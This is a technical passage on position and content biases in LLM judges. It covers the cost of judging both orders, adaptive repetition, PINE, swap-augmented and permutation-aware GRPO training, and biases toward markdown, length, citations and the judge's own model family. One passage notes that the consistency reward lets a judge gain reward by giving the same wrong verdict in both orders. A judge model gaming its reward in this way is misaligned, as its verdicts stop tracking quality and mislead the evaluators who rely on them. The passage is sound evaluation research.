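Judging both orders takes twice as many calls to the judge as judging one, and other remedies can take many more. The table lists the calls per item, where an item is a pair of answers or a question with n options.

| Procedure | Calls per item | Two options | Four options | Five options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One order | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
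| Both orders | 2 | 2 | – | – |
| k judgments in each of two orders | 2k | 6 if k = 3 | – | – |
| Cyclic permutation | n | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Full permutation | n! | 2 | 24 | 120 |
| PriDe, prior from 5% of items | 0.05n + 0.95 | 1.05 | 1.15 | 1.20 |

PriDe takes almost as little computation as judging in a single order, but only if the provider reveals label probabilities. Estimating them from many sampled verdicts takes far more computation than judging in a second order.

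### The bill for one benchmark

*SP^2DPO* (2026), a paper on training models from preference pairs, warns that judging can dominate an experiment's budget and lists the quantities that set the cost. Together they give

cost = items × calls per item × retry factor × (input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price).

PreferenceBench has 2,000 pairs. Suppose each call uses 1,500 input tokens and 300 output tokens and never needs a retry. Real token counts depend on the length of the answers. Anthropic's *Pricing* lists Claude Haiku 5.5 at $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens, Claude Opus 5.5 at $4 and $20, and Claude Fable 5.2 at $8 and $40.

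| Procedure | Calls | Haiku 5.5 | Opus 5.5 | Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One order | 2,000 | $0.60 | $24 | $48 |
| Both orders | 4,000 | $1.20 | $48 | $96 |
| Three judgments in each order | 12,000 | $3.60 | $144 | $288 |
| Twelve judgments in each order | 48,000 | $14.40 | $576 | $1,152 |

OpenAI's *Pricing* lists GPT-6 Astra at $10 and $50, which comes to $60 for one order and $120 for both.

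The choice of model affects the cost far more than judging in a second order does, since a call to Opus costs 40 times as much as a call to Haiku. The length of the written reasoning can also matter more than the second order. If Opus wrote 3,000 tokens per verdict instead of 300, judging a single order would cost $132 instead of $24.

Judging each pair in the second order as well is cheap for one benchmark but becomes expensive when a judge supplies training rewards. Over a million comparisons, it adds $300 with Haiku and $12,000 with Opus.

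Both companies halve their prices for batches of requests that can wait, so judging both orders in a batch costs the same as judging one order immediately. Anthropic also charges much less for input that the model has recently processed, a twentieth of the normal price for Opus 5.5. This discount mostly helps when the same order is repeated, because the whole prompt recurs. After a swap, the two prompts match only up to the start of the first answer.

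### More pairs or both orders

An evaluator who wants a chatbot's average win rate can use N judge calls on N pairs, each in a random order, or on N/2 pairs, each in both orders. Both methods estimate the judge's average score for the chatbot over both orders, but one may be more precise.

Suppose the score from one call is the overall average plus three independent effects:

- The pair effect has variance s², because the chatbot wins more clearly on some pairs than on others.
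- The order effect is +b if the chatbot's answer comes first and −b if it comes second.
- The noise has variance t², because the judge may score the same input differently on a rerun.

With N pairs in random order, each score contains all three effects, so the average has variance

(s² + b² + t²)/N.

With N/2 pairs in both orders, the order effect cancels within each pair and averaging two calls halves the noise variance. The score for each pair therefore has variance s² + t²/2, and the average over N/2 pairs has variance

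(s² + t²/2)/(N/2) = (2s² + t²)/N.

Judging both orders is more precise only if b² exceeds s². The second call on a pair removes the order effect, but using that call to judge another pair often improves precision more.

With s = 0.25, b = 0.15, t = 0.1 and 1,000 calls, judging 1,000 pairs once each in random order gives the win rate a standard error of 0.97 percentage points. Judging 500 pairs in both orders gives 1.16 points.

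A better plan is to judge N different pairs, with the chatbot first in exactly half of them. The order effects then cancel across pairs, leaving a variance of (s² + t²)/N and a standard error of 0.85 points in the example. In *CyclicJudge*, Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026) proved the equivalent result for panels of judge models, where some judges are more lenient than others. Their formulas become the three above when the two orders take the place of the judges.

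They also tested the plans on MT-Bench with five models, each serving as both chatbot and judge, and five judge calls per question. The top-ranked chatbot differed from the full panel's choice in 20% of simulated evaluations when the judges took turns, 27% when all five scored the same answers, and 33% when a random judge scored each answer. The standard was the panel's own average, so these figures do not measure agreement with humans.

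### When the comparison changes

The formulas assume that fresh pairs cost nothing beyond the judge call. In practice, a fresh pair may need a new question and two new answers. If obtaining one costs as much as c judge calls, both orders beat a random order when

(1 + c)b² + ct²/2 > s².

In the example, this happens once a fresh pair costs about as much as 1.5 judge calls. An evaluator who has money left over but can't buy more pairs should also judge both orders.

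The formulas also assume that the order effect is the same on every pair. We can drop that assumption for a judge that must choose a winner and always gives the same verdict on the same input. Let W be the chatbot's win rate over both orders and f the flip rate. A single vote in random order has variance W(1 − W). Flips contribute f/4 of this, because a flipped pair scores 1 in one order and 0 in the other, and the rest is variance between pairs. Both orders are then more precise only if

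f > 2W(1 − W).

More than 50% of pairs would have to flip for a chatbot that wins half its comparisons, and more than 32% for one that wins 80%. Most of the stronger judges described so far flip less often than that on close contests, so when fresh pairs are free, a random order usually gives a more precise win rate.

Repeats in the same order are also a poor way to estimate an average, because they reduce only t², while fresh pairs reduce both s² and t². Yagubyan recommends that leaderboards require several trials per comparison, but fresh pairs are the better choice until the evaluator runs out of them.

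For a verdict on a single pair, s² is irrelevant because judging other pairs cannot improve that verdict. Two calls in one randomly chosen order leave a variance of b² + t²/2, while one call in each order leaves t²/2. A developer choosing the better of two answers as a training example should therefore have the pair judged once in each order.

### Repeating only the contested pairs

When each verdict matters, the evaluator can save calls by repeating only the comparisons that remain undecided. Vardasbi, Penha and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Adaptive Repetition for Mitigating Position Bias in LLM-Based Ranking* with three unnamed language models. The models judged 1,449 pairs of documents for relevance to a search query, and about 3,400 pairs of answers with a known preference. The baseline was a majority vote over 24 calls, 12 in each order.

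Their stopping rule has four steps:

1. Judge the pair once in each order.
2. If one answer has more votes, declare it the winner and stop.
3. If the votes are level, judge the pair once more in each order and check again.
4. If the votes are still level after 12 rounds, record a tie.

The rule works because, on nearly every pair, at least one order produces the same verdict every time. Vardasbi and colleagues suggest that this happens when the answer the judge prefers is also in the position the judge favors. Suppose X always wins when it comes first. Y can then tie only by winning every time in the other order. If X wins even once in that order, Y can't catch up, so more calls would not change the majority.

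The verdict varied in both orders on 0.7% to 6.3% of pairs, depending on the model and dataset. The running example, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3 for X, is such a pair. If each call draws its verdict independently, the rule stops after about six calls on average and picks Y 21% of the time. A majority of 24 calls picks Y only 6% of the time, so stopping early makes the verdict less reliable on these pairs.

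The table gives the average number of calls per pair for the basic rule and for a version that also uses the judge's stated confidence.

| Task and model | Basic rule | With confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Answers, model 1 | 3.60 | 2.69 |
| Answers, model 2 | 3.33 | 2.59 |
| Answers, model 3 | 9.43 | 4.71 |
| Documents, model 1 | 3.58 | 2.65 |
| Documents, model 2 | 3.11 | 2.43 |
| Documents, model 3 | 4.83 | 2.93 |

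Vardasbi and colleagues report that the basic rule uses 81% fewer calls than the 24-call majority and matches its accuracy in every test. On average, the rule still uses more than twice as many calls as judging each order once.

The basic rule was also more accurate than judging each order once, though Vardasbi and colleagues plot accuracy only relative to the 24-call result. Every pair in the data has a preferred item, so if ties counted as errors, some of the advantage came from producing fewer ties.

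In the version with confidence, a linear model uses the judge's stated confidence to predict g, the gap between the two answers' shares of the votes. The model is fitted on 10% of the pairs, each judged 24 times. The evaluator then runs at most 12(1 − g) + 1 rounds, so a predicted gap of 0.5 allows up to seven.

Vardasbi and colleagues say that their averages include this sample, but five of the six reported averages are below 3, which is too low. If 10% of pairs take 24 calls and the rest take at least two, the average is at least 4.2. Adding the sample would raise the overall average from 3.0 to about 5.1 calls, more than the basic rule's 4.6. The confidence version therefore saves calls only if the evaluator can reuse the fitted model on many more pairs.

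Balancing the order across pairs removes only the average order effect. In one dataset, model 1 leaned towards the first answer on 30% of pairs and towards the second on 33%, so the average effect was close to zero and balancing would have helped very little. Repeating the undecided pairs deals with each pair's own order effect.

*LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (2026) divides a fixed number of calls among items to keep the largest error small. Items whose scores vary more need more calls, and an item with four times the score variance of another needs about four times as many calls for an equally precise average.

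### Changing the model's attention

An evaluator with access to a model's internals can make the verdict independent of the order of the answers in a single run. *Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) traces order effects to causal attention and position encoding. Causal attention lets each token draw only on earlier tokens, so the model processes the second answer in light of the first but not the reverse. Position encoding marks where each token stands in the text.

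Their method, PINE, changes both:

1. Each answer's tokens can attend to the other answer as well as to earlier tokens of their own. The order of words within an answer still counts.
2. While the model processes an answer, PINE treats that answer as the last one in the prompt, whichever came last in reality.
3. For the text after both answers, including the verdict, PINE measures how strongly each token attends to each answer when position is ignored. It places the answer with more attention closer to that token.

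None of these steps uses the original order, and Wang, Zhang and colleagues prove that the output cannot depend on that order if every layer follows these steps. The proof covers only position. Swapping the labels "A" and "B" changes the text itself, so a bias toward one label can remain.

They report gains of 8 to 10 percentage points for most models on the reasoning part of RewardBench, compared with placing the better answer first or second at random. But random placement should give an accuracy close to the mean of the two fixed placements, and for several models it was much lower:

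| Judge | Better answer first | Better answer second | Mean of the two | Random placement | PINE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 80.3% | 66.0% | 73.2% | 65.3% | 73.4% |
| Llama-3-70B | 87.8% | 80.3% | 84.1% | 78.9% | 87.6% |
| Qwen-1.5-72B | 83.0% | 68.7% | 75.9% | 68.2% | 69.0% |
| Qwen-1.5-110B | 90.0% | 73.0% | 81.5% | 78.0% | 86.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 93.7% | 76.0% | 84.9% | 85.5% | 91.3% |

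Compared with the mean, Llama-3-8B gains almost nothing and Qwen-1.5-72B loses seven points. The other three models gain between 3.5 and 6.5 points, which is more convincing. Over all of RewardBench, PINE beat permutation averaging by 0.8 points for Llama-3-8B and by 0.2 for Qwen-1.5-7B.

PINE needs only a single run, but that run took about twice as long as normal judging, roughly the same as running both orders, although Wang, Zhang and colleagues had not optimised their code. Its advantage over averaging is that the judge gives one verdict and one explanation, so there is no second verdict to contradict the first. Evaluators cannot use PINE on models they can reach only through a provider's interface. Building the invariance into the model also changes what a swap test can reveal, which a later section covers.

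### Swapped training examples

A developer can instead use both answer orders during training, rather than each time the judge compares two answers. In *JudgeLM*, Zhu, Wang and Wang (2023) trained open-weight judges on verdicts from GPT-4. Their swap augmentation copies a training example and swaps both the answers and their GPT-4 scores, so the better score stays with the same answer when its position changes.

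They tested this on a judge with 7 billion parameters and 3,500 training examples. For comparison, they also trained the judge on more examples without swapping:

| Training data | Agreement with GPT-4 | Same result in both orders |
|---|---|---|
| 3,500 examples | 75.9% | 73.5% |
| 3,500 examples with swapped copies | 76.5% | 78.9% |
| 10,000 examples | 78.9% | 78.3% |
| 100,000 examples | 83.7% | 82.6% |

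Swapping improved consistency about as much as nearly tripling the data did, and it required no new verdicts from GPT-4. It improved agreement much less, and the judge still changed its result on a fifth of the pairs.

Most of the cost is in the training data. Zhu, Wang and Wang paid about $4,000 for the 100,000 examples, or four cents each. When the finished judge gave scores without reasons, it judged 5,000 pairs in three minutes on eight GPUs. Judging them again in the other order would have taken about three minutes more, so avoiding the second call saved little.

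### Rewarding the same choice in both orders

Permutation-aware GRPO, a training method from Zheng, Yuan and colleagues, goes further and rewards consistency directly. Ordinary GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning in which the model produces several outputs for each prompt and training reinforces those with above-average rewards. If a judge always picks the first answer, its outputs for a given prompt are all right or all wrong, depending on whether the better answer comes first. They therefore earn equal rewards, so none is above average and the judge learns nothing.

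The permutation-aware version puts eight outputs from each order into one group of 16 and compares each output with the group's average. In the same example, the right verdicts are now above average and the wrong ones below, so training works against the position bias.

A consistency reward also matches each output in one order with an output in the other. Both receive +1 if they choose the same answer and −1 if they don't, on top of +1 for a correct verdict and −1 for a wrong one. Leaving aside small terms for length and format, the rewards are:

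| Verdicts in the two orders | Total rewards | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | +2 and +2 | +2 |
| Both wrong | 0 and 0 | 0 |
| One right, one wrong | 0 and −2 | −1 |

A judge gets a higher reward for being wrong in both orders than for being right in only one. The correctness reward still makes two right verdicts the best result, but on pairs the judge cannot assess, it can raise its reward just by giving the same verdict in both orders.

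The results for Llama-3.1-8B need to be compared with those of both the untrained model and the model trained with ordinary GRPO, which used the two orders as separate prompts. The untrained model in the table writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict.

| Benchmark | Accuracy, untrained | Accuracy, GRPO | Accuracy, permutation-aware | Same answer in both orders, untrained | Same answer, GRPO | Same answer, permutation-aware |
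|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 68.7% | 75.7% | 77.6% | 68.2% | 80.6% | 88.0% |
| JudgeBench | 39.0% | 48.2% | 57.1% | 48.5% | 56.1% | 58.3% |
| PreferenceBench | 70.3% | 82.2% | 86.2% | 61.3% | 85.1% | 87.2% |
| RewardBench | 67.5% | 70.9% | 71.0% | 76.2% | 76.9% | 82.7% |

Ordinary training produced most of the accuracy gain on every benchmark except JudgeBench, where the reported accuracy of 57.1% cannot be right. The trained judge was right in both orders on 32.4% of JudgeBench pairs and flipped on 41.7%. A flipped pair is right in at most one of its two orders, so mean accuracy is at most 32.4 + 20.9 = 53.3%. The permutation-aware changes added 2.1 to 7.4 points of consistency over ordinary GRPO for this model, but only 0.7 to 1.8 points for the larger Qwen3-32B, which was already more consistent.

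This method also needs both a preferred answer for every training pair and access to the model's weights. OpenAI, for example, has closed its fine-tuning service to new users.

Training takes 16 outputs per pair in each pass through the data, and Zheng, Yuan and colleagues made two passes. With 10,000 training pairs, that would be 320,000 outputs, plus the computation needed to update the model. Judging each pair in only one order saves one call per pair, so the developer would have to judge more than 320,000 pairs to save as much computation as the training used. The trained Llama model still flipped on 12% to 42% of pairs, so an evaluator who needs exact invariance would have to judge both orders anyway.

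## What remains in the averaged scores: lost sensitivity and content biases

Averaging a judge's scores over both orders of the answers gives a verdict that doesn't depend on the order. But position bias still pulls the averaged scores towards one half, so they respond less to a real difference in quality. Averaging also doesn't remove preferences for an answer's formatting, length or origin, because these apply in either position.

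### How position bias weakens a preference

In *OSCAR*, Liu and colleagues use the split of log-odds into a preference term and a position term, β, introduced earlier. They write the preference term as γx. Here x is how much better X is than Y, and γ is the judge's sensitivity, meaning how strongly its preference responds to a real difference in quality. The averaged probability for X is then

m(x) = ½ [σ(γx + β) + σ(γx − β)],

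where σ turns log-odds into a probability.

When the answers are equally good, x is zero and the average is exactly one half, so averaging has removed the lean towards the first slot. But as X gets better, the average rises more slowly than the score of a judge without position bias. A small change in log-odds changes a probability p by p(1 − p) times as much, a factor that is largest at p = ½ and close to zero when p is near 0 or 1. A judge without position bias starts from ½, where this factor is ¼. A biased judge starts from a high probability in one order and a low one in the other, and both probabilities change less.

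Let D be the judge's net preference for the first slot between equally good answers, meaning the probability that it picks the first minus the probability that it picks the second. The two starting probabilities are then (1 + D)/2 and (1 − D)/2. Their product is (1 − D²)/4, so near equal quality

sensitivity of the averaged scores = γ(1 − D²).

In the running example, β is 1.52. Given two equally good answers, this judge would pick the first 82% of the time and the second 18%, so D is 0.64 and the predicted factor is 0.59. The judge's preference for X is 0.68 in log-odds, while the averaged probability of 0.60 corresponds to log-odds of 0.41. The ratio of 0.41 to 0.68 is 0.60, close to the predicted factor even though X and Y are not equally good.

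| First slot's share between equal answers | D | Sensitivity that remains |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 100% |
| 60% | 0.2 | 96% |
| 70% | 0.4 | 84% |
| 80% | 0.6 | 64% |
| 90% | 0.8 | 36% |
| 95% | 0.9 | 19% |

Because the formula squares D, a mild bias costs very little.

Liu and colleagues prove that some sensitivity is lost at every quality gap. The general factor is 1 − d²/[m(1 − m)], where d² is the variance between the two orders. In the running example it is 1 − 0.09/0.24 = 0.63. So the d² that averaging removes from the squared error also determines how much sensitivity is lost.

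### The winner stays the same

In this model, the average is above one half whenever X is better and below it whenever Y is better, so an evaluator who can read exact probabilities and only needs a winner loses nothing. The lost sensitivity matters when the evaluator has to sample verdicts, uses the size of the preference as a training reward, or compares several judges.

Suppose one chatbot is slightly better than another by the same amount on every pair, and each call draws its verdict at random from the judge's probabilities. Detecting the difference then takes 1/(1 − D²) times as many calls as with an unbiased judge of the same γ if the judge compares each pair in both orders, and 1/(1 − D²)² times as many if it compares each pair once in a random order. For D = 0.64, these factors are 1.7 and 2.9.

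Adding a position term to the statistical model corrects the estimate of γ but does not improve on the 1.7. When a judge picks the first answer almost regardless of quality, its verdicts contain little information about quality, and no later analysis can recover what is missing.

### The prediction on real judges

Liu and colleagues tested the formula on 35,839 verdicts in which 18 judges compared answers from 45 chatbots. They used 594 questions to estimate each judge's position term and each chatbot's quality. They then kept those quality scores fixed and used 198 other questions to estimate each judge's sensitivity twice, once without the position term and once with it. The formula predicts that the first estimate will be (1 − D²) times the second.

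Three judges had estimates of zero and gave no usable ratio. For the other 15, the logarithms of the observed and predicted ratios had a correlation of 0.99. Six of the 15 show the range:

| Judge | D | Sensitivity, position ignored | Sensitivity, position included | Observed ratio | Predicted ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3n-E4B | 0.79 | 0.289 | 0.610 | 0.47 | 0.38 |
| Llama-4-Scout | −0.71 | 0.356 | 0.672 | 0.53 | 0.49 |
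| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.48 | 0.353 | 0.415 | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.26 | 1.035 | 1.067 | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.18 | 0.832 | 0.862 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| deepseek-chat | −0.06 | 0.646 | 0.642 | 1.01 | 1.00 |

The correlation is only weak evidence that judges behave as the model assumes. Both estimates come from the same verdicts, and when quality gaps are small and the orders are balanced, the arithmetic makes them differ by about 1 − D² whatever those verdicts were. The correlation does confirm that the approximation works for gaps of realistic size. Predicting verdicts on questions held out from fitting is a better check of the model, and including the position term lowered the logarithmic loss of those predictions by 14–23% on four datasets.

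The correction did not help the most biased judges. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B and Mixtral-8x7B both had a D above 0.9, and their estimated sensitivity was zero even with the position term included.

All these fits used verdicts in the order shown, without averaging. Liu and colleagues separately tested averaged scores, using the answer pairs that a judge had seen in both orders. They fitted the averages without a position term and divided the resulting sensitivities by the position-adjusted ones. The median ratio for the same 15 judges was 0.93, and 11 of the ratios were below one. Averaging reduced sensitivity by 7% or less for half the judges, but by 29% for Gemma-3n-E4B and 46% for Llama-4-Scout.

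### When evaluators drop the least sensitive judges

Evaluators who pool several judges sometimes use a model that estimates a quality score for each chatbot and a sensitivity for each judge. They treat a judge with low sensitivity as unreliable and give it less influence. *Who can we trust?* (Qian, Sun and colleagues, 2026) fits such a model and reports that its reliability parameter correlates strongly with independent measures of how well each judge evaluates. According to Liu and colleagues, that paper averages over both presentation orders before fitting the model, so position bias can lower its reliability estimates too.

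Position bias can't explain all the differences in sensitivity between judges, though. Liu and colleagues compared the published sensitivities of eight judges with how unevenly each judge chose between the slots. The two rankings were almost exact opposites, with a correlation of −0.98. But for the three most sensitive judges, the formula predicts losses of only 1.5% to 6.6%, too little to explain why their sensitivities ranged from 2.8 to 3.5. Judges with less position bias also seem to be better at recognising quality.

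The choice of statistical model can change which judges an evaluator drops. When Liu and colleagues added a position term, the set of three least sensitive judges changed on three of the four datasets. On UltraFeedback, a collection of chatbot answers with ratings, Mixtral-8x7B moved from 19th of 20 judges to 15th. On MT-Bench, the model without a position term ranked Claude-v1 first among six chatbots. With the term, GPT-4 came first, as it did in human votes.

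The dropped judges and the changed ranking both come from comparing a fit that ignores position with one that includes it, using verdicts in their original order rather than averaged scores. Some of the change may come from an uneven order, which averaging would have corrected, so these results don't show that an averaged judge would put Claude-v1 first.

Liu and colleagues conclude that low estimated sensitivity alone is not evidence of an unreliable judge. This is right if "unreliable" means unable to recognise quality. An evaluator may still have good reason to drop a strongly biased judge, because each call to it gives less information. But if the judge stays in the pool, giving it less weight because of its lower sensitivity counts the bias twice, since the bias has already pulled its averaged scores closer to one half.

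### What balanced order protects against

Balancing the order still prevents much larger errors. Liu and colleagues show that when a model ignores a small position term β, the error in its estimates grows in proportion to β if the order is unbalanced, but to β² if it is balanced.

In their example, a judge has a sensitivity of 1 and a position term of 1. A model without a position term estimates the sensitivity at about 0.8 if the better answer comes first in half of the comparisons, and at 0.53 if it comes first in only 40% of them. The ten-point imbalance lowers the estimate by about 0.27, which is more than the loss of about 0.2 that remains after balancing.

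This protection requires the order to be balanced for every judge and every pair of chatbots. Suppose a chatbot appears in each slot equally often overall, but always first against strong opponents and second against weak ones. A judge that favours the first slot will then make the strong opponents look weaker than they are and the weak ones look stronger.

### Preferences that move with the answer

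*The Format is the Filter* (Gondara, Novikova and colleagues, 2026) applies the split into preference and position terms to verdicts on a scale from +2 (a strong win for the first slot) to −2 (a strong win for the second). Half the difference between a pair's verdicts in the two answer orders gives q, the judge's preference for one answer. Half their sum gives b, its preference for the first slot.

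They ran 500 comparisons per judge, each in both orders. The average b was −0.33 for both DeepSeek V4-Flash and Qwen3.5-9B, which leaned towards the second slot, and +0.89 for Nemotron-3-Nano, which leaned towards the first. The correlation between q and the difference in GPT-4's ratings of the two answers was 0.44 for DeepSeek, 0.37 for Qwen and 0.10 for Nemotron. Even with Nemotron's large slot preference removed, its verdicts barely tracked the ratings, although these came from a model rather than from people.

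The term q includes everything about the answer that attracts the judge, whether or not it is quality. Suppose the judge in the running example also likes markdown, the marks that produce headings, bullet points and bold type, and that markdown adds 1.0 to an answer's log-odds:

| Formatting | Probability of X, X first | Probability of X, X second | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both plain | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
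| Only X in markdown | 0.96 | 0.54 | 0.75 |
| Only Y in markdown | 0.77 | 0.14 | 0.45 |

Moving the markdown from X to Y changes the averaged winner, even though the content stays the same. When only X has markdown, the judge also stops changing its verdict when the order is swapped. Its position bias is as large as before, but its bias toward markdown is strong enough that X wins in both orders. A content bias can therefore make a judge look more reliable in the swap test.

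An evaluator cannot separate such a bias from quality using comparisons alone. According to *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, the only exception is the position term, which the evaluator can identify by judging a pair in both orders.

Liu and colleagues illustrate the problem with judges that may favour or penalise chatbots from their own model family. Suppose two families each have one chatbot and one judge, and both judges rate the chatbots equal whichever chatbot's answer comes first. The chatbots may really be equal. Or the first may be better by 1.0 in log-odds, which would normally win it 73% of comparisons, but its own family's judge marks it down by 1.0 and the other judge favours its own family's chatbot by 1.0. The verdicts are the same in both cases. A judge from a third family can distinguish them, provided it is not biased for or against either family.

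### Markdown

Soumik measured the preference for markdown on 50 questions. Each had two answers with the same content, one in markdown and one in plain prose, and each judge saw them in both positions. The style bias is the share of verdicts for markdown minus the share for prose:

| Judge | All topics | Mathematics | Factual questions | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.25 |
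| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.72 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.68 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| GPT-4o | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.40 | −0.45 |

These figures already average over position, so averaging the two orders would not change them. The tie-on-flip rule changed them by at most 0.06. Asking for step-by-step reasoning helped more, lowering the bias from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude.

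GPT-4o's overall figure is low because its preferences for markdown in factual answers and for prose in creative writing offset each other. The figures for individual topics are rough, since each topic has only ten questions.

Markdown can make a technical answer easier to read, so some preference for it may be legitimate. To check, Soumik and a volunteer each chose the answer they would rather read on 30 of the pairs. They picked markdown 57% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro picked it on 97% of the same pairs, Gemini 2.5 Flash on 90%, Claude on 83%, Llama on 73% and GPT-4o on 53%.

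The figure for Llama understates its preference, because judges could declare ties and the two human annotators never did. Llama tied on about seven pairs and picked markdown on 22 of the other 23. Two annotators are too few to estimate the human rate precisely, and they agreed on only 53% of the pairs. But their disagreement is still informative, because every judge except GPT-4o strongly preferred markdown on the same pairs.

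### Length and model family

A larger study finds smaller biases on ordinary answers. *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 judges with human annotators on 2,205 answer pairs in seven languages, using verdicts from both orders of each pair. The judges chose the longer answer in 64.9% of comparisons and the humans in 60.2%. On overall quality, judges and humans favoured longer answers about equally when the lengths differed by less than a quarter. When one answer was at least twice as long as the other, the judges favoured it 9.1 percentage points more often than the humans did.

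Longer answers also differ in content, so the gap does not measure a pure preference for length. Soumik came closer to measuring one by padding answers without adding facts. Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.5 Pro clearly preferred the padded versions, with biases of 0.44 and 0.40, while Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred the shorter ones, at −0.12.

Mikhailov and colleagues also looked at 12 combinations of a judge and a model from the same family. In nine of them, the judge favoured the related model's answers by 5.2 to 11.0 points, compared with humans and unrelated judges. The largest bias was for GPT-5 judging answers from GPT-4. Llama-3.3-70B slightly disfavoured its own answers. Only one annotator labelled each pair, so part of any difference between judges and humans may reflect one person's taste.

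In Liu and colleagues' data, position predicted a judge's verdicts much better than length or family did. Once the predictive model included position, adding length and family clearly improved its predictions on only one of the four datasets. But averaging over both answer orders can cancel a large position effect, while even a small preference for length or family pushes every comparison of the same two chatbots in the same direction.

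### Citations and the identical-answer test

TraceJudgeBench, Zhao and colleagues' benchmark, shows that a content bias can persist when judges see the answers in both orders. In one test, judges given a simple prompt compared answers that differed only in their citations. Across both orders, GPT-5.5 chose the cited answer in 85.8% of verdicts on general-knowledge questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 50.9% and DeepSeek V4-Flash in 47.2%. Nearly all the other verdicts were ties.

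Extra length does not explain this preference. Versions with only source labels added still won 58.8% of GPT-5.5's verdicts, but versions with filler text and no citations added lost 99.5% of them.

The same preference affected a comparison of whole systems. GPT-5.5 compared a system that displayed citations with one that gave the same support without them, judging 200 questions in both orders. It chose the cited version in 371 of the 400 verdicts and called the other 29 ties. The cited version therefore won in both orders on at least 171 questions, and the tie-on-flip rule would record each of those as a win.

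Zhao and colleagues also tested their judges for a general position bias by showing them two identical answers without citations. Claude rated them tied in all 1,200 comparisons, and DeepSeek did so in all 400. But order affected both judges when only one answer had citations. The identical-answer test did not include GPT-5.5, whose preference for the cited answer differed by only 2.7 points between the two orders.

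Zhao and colleagues conclude that the order effect depends on the citations. Their control doesn't establish that because it used identical answers, which are easy for a judge that can declare a tie, as Soumik's study also found. Gondara and colleagues' results suggest that citations aren't necessary. Their DeepSeek V4-Flash judge called 95.8% of identical pairs a tie but tended to favour the second answer when the answers differed in ordinary ways. A control that used differently worded answers of equal quality, both without citations, could show whether the effect depends on citations or only on the answers being different.

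## Why the averaged judge always passes the swap test

Zhao and colleagues could see that order affected Claude's and DeepSeek's verdicts because they kept the results of the two orders separate. If they had averaged the results first and then run a swap test, they would have found no order effect in any judge, however much order affected its individual verdicts.

### The argument in steps

Let J(X, Y) again stand for the probability that the raw judge prefers X when X comes first.

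1. The averaged verdict for X is J̄(X, Y) = ½ [J(X, Y) + 1 − J(Y, X)].
2. Swapping the input gives the averaged verdict for Y, which is J̄(Y, X) = ½ [J(Y, X) + 1 − J(X, Y)].
3. Restated as a verdict on X, the second result is 1 − J̄(Y, X) = ½ [J(X, Y) + 1 − J(Y, X)].
4. Steps 1 and 3 contain the same terms, so the discrepancy between the two orders is zero.

None of the steps assumes anything about J. It could be an expert's opinion or a rule that never reads the answers.

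*Provably Strict Generalisation Benefit for Equivariant Models* (2021) gives the general form of this result. Any function splits into a symmetric part, which averaging leaves unchanged, and an antisymmetric part, which averaging removes. In the running example, the scores of 0.9 and 0.3 have a symmetric part of 0.6 and an antisymmetric part of ±0.3. A swap test measures only the antisymmetric part, so the averaged judge always passes.

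An averaged judge passes the swap test whether it is good or bad, so passing is no evidence of either. Suppose a developer thinks a judge is equally likely to be good or bad, and knows that good raw judges pass 90% of the time and bad ones 30%. If the raw judge passes, the probability that it is good rises from 50% to 75%, but if the averaged judge passes, the probability stays at 50%.

A procedure can even pass the swap test without reducing position bias at all. *Frame Averaging for Invariant and Equivariant Network Design* (2021) shows that a function can become invariant by averaging over a small, well-chosen subset of the transformations, sometimes just one. For a judge, one such choice is to show the two answers in alphabetical order, which takes a single call. Swapping the input then changes nothing because sorting restores the same order, so the flip rate is zero. The judge in the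 running example keeps all its position bias and still gives X either 0.9 or 0.3, depending on whether X comes first alphabetically.

### Four judges that all pass

In this example, four raw judges compare a pair in which X is better and Y is longer. Each judge always gives the same verdict on the same input, and a tie counts as 0.5.

| Raw judge | Score for X, X first | Score for X, X second | Raw judge flips | Averaged score for X | Discrepancy after averaging |
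|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 1 | 1 | no | 1 | 0 |
| Always picks the first slot | 1 | 0 | yes | 0.5 | 0 |
| Prefers the longer answer | 0 | 0 | no | 0 | 0 |
| Always says tie | 0.5 | 0.5 | no | 0.5 | 0 |

The swap test catches only one of the three bad judges before averaging and none afterward. Averaging also makes two of the judges indistinguishable, because the one that always picks the first slot and the one that always says tie both give 0.5 on every pair.

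Real judges can come close to the second row, with the slots reversed. On SummEval, Zhang and colleagues found 908 comparisons in which Claude Haiku 4.5's verdict depended on the order. It chose the second slot both times in 794 of them and the first slot both times in one. DeepSeek V4-Flash's verdict depended on the order in 142 comparisons, and it favoured the second slot in 68 and the first in 38. The estimated position terms were −2.35 for Haiku and −0.11 for DeepSeek. Under their model, −2.35 means the second of two equally good answers wins about 91% of the time. Averaging each judge over both orders would give the two identical swap-test results.

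An evaluator who stores only the averages cannot recover the position term later. Measuring it requires the difference between the scores in the two orders, and an average of 0.6 could come from 0.9 and 0.3 or from 0.6 and 0.6.

### How much of the test each remedy leaves

| Procedure | What a swap test of the final verdict measures | What it can still show about order |
|---|---|---|
| Raw judge, each pair in random order | Order effect and noise | Everything it could before |
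| Training on both orders | Order effect left after training, and noise | Most of it |
| Global label prior or batch calibration | Flips that a single threshold cannot remove, and noise | Part of it |
| Averaging or tie-on-flip, with fresh random samples | Noise | Nothing |
| Averaging or tie-on-flip, with the same outputs reused | Zero | Nothing |
| Architectural invariance, as in PINE | Zero | Nothing, and there are no separate verdicts to inspect |

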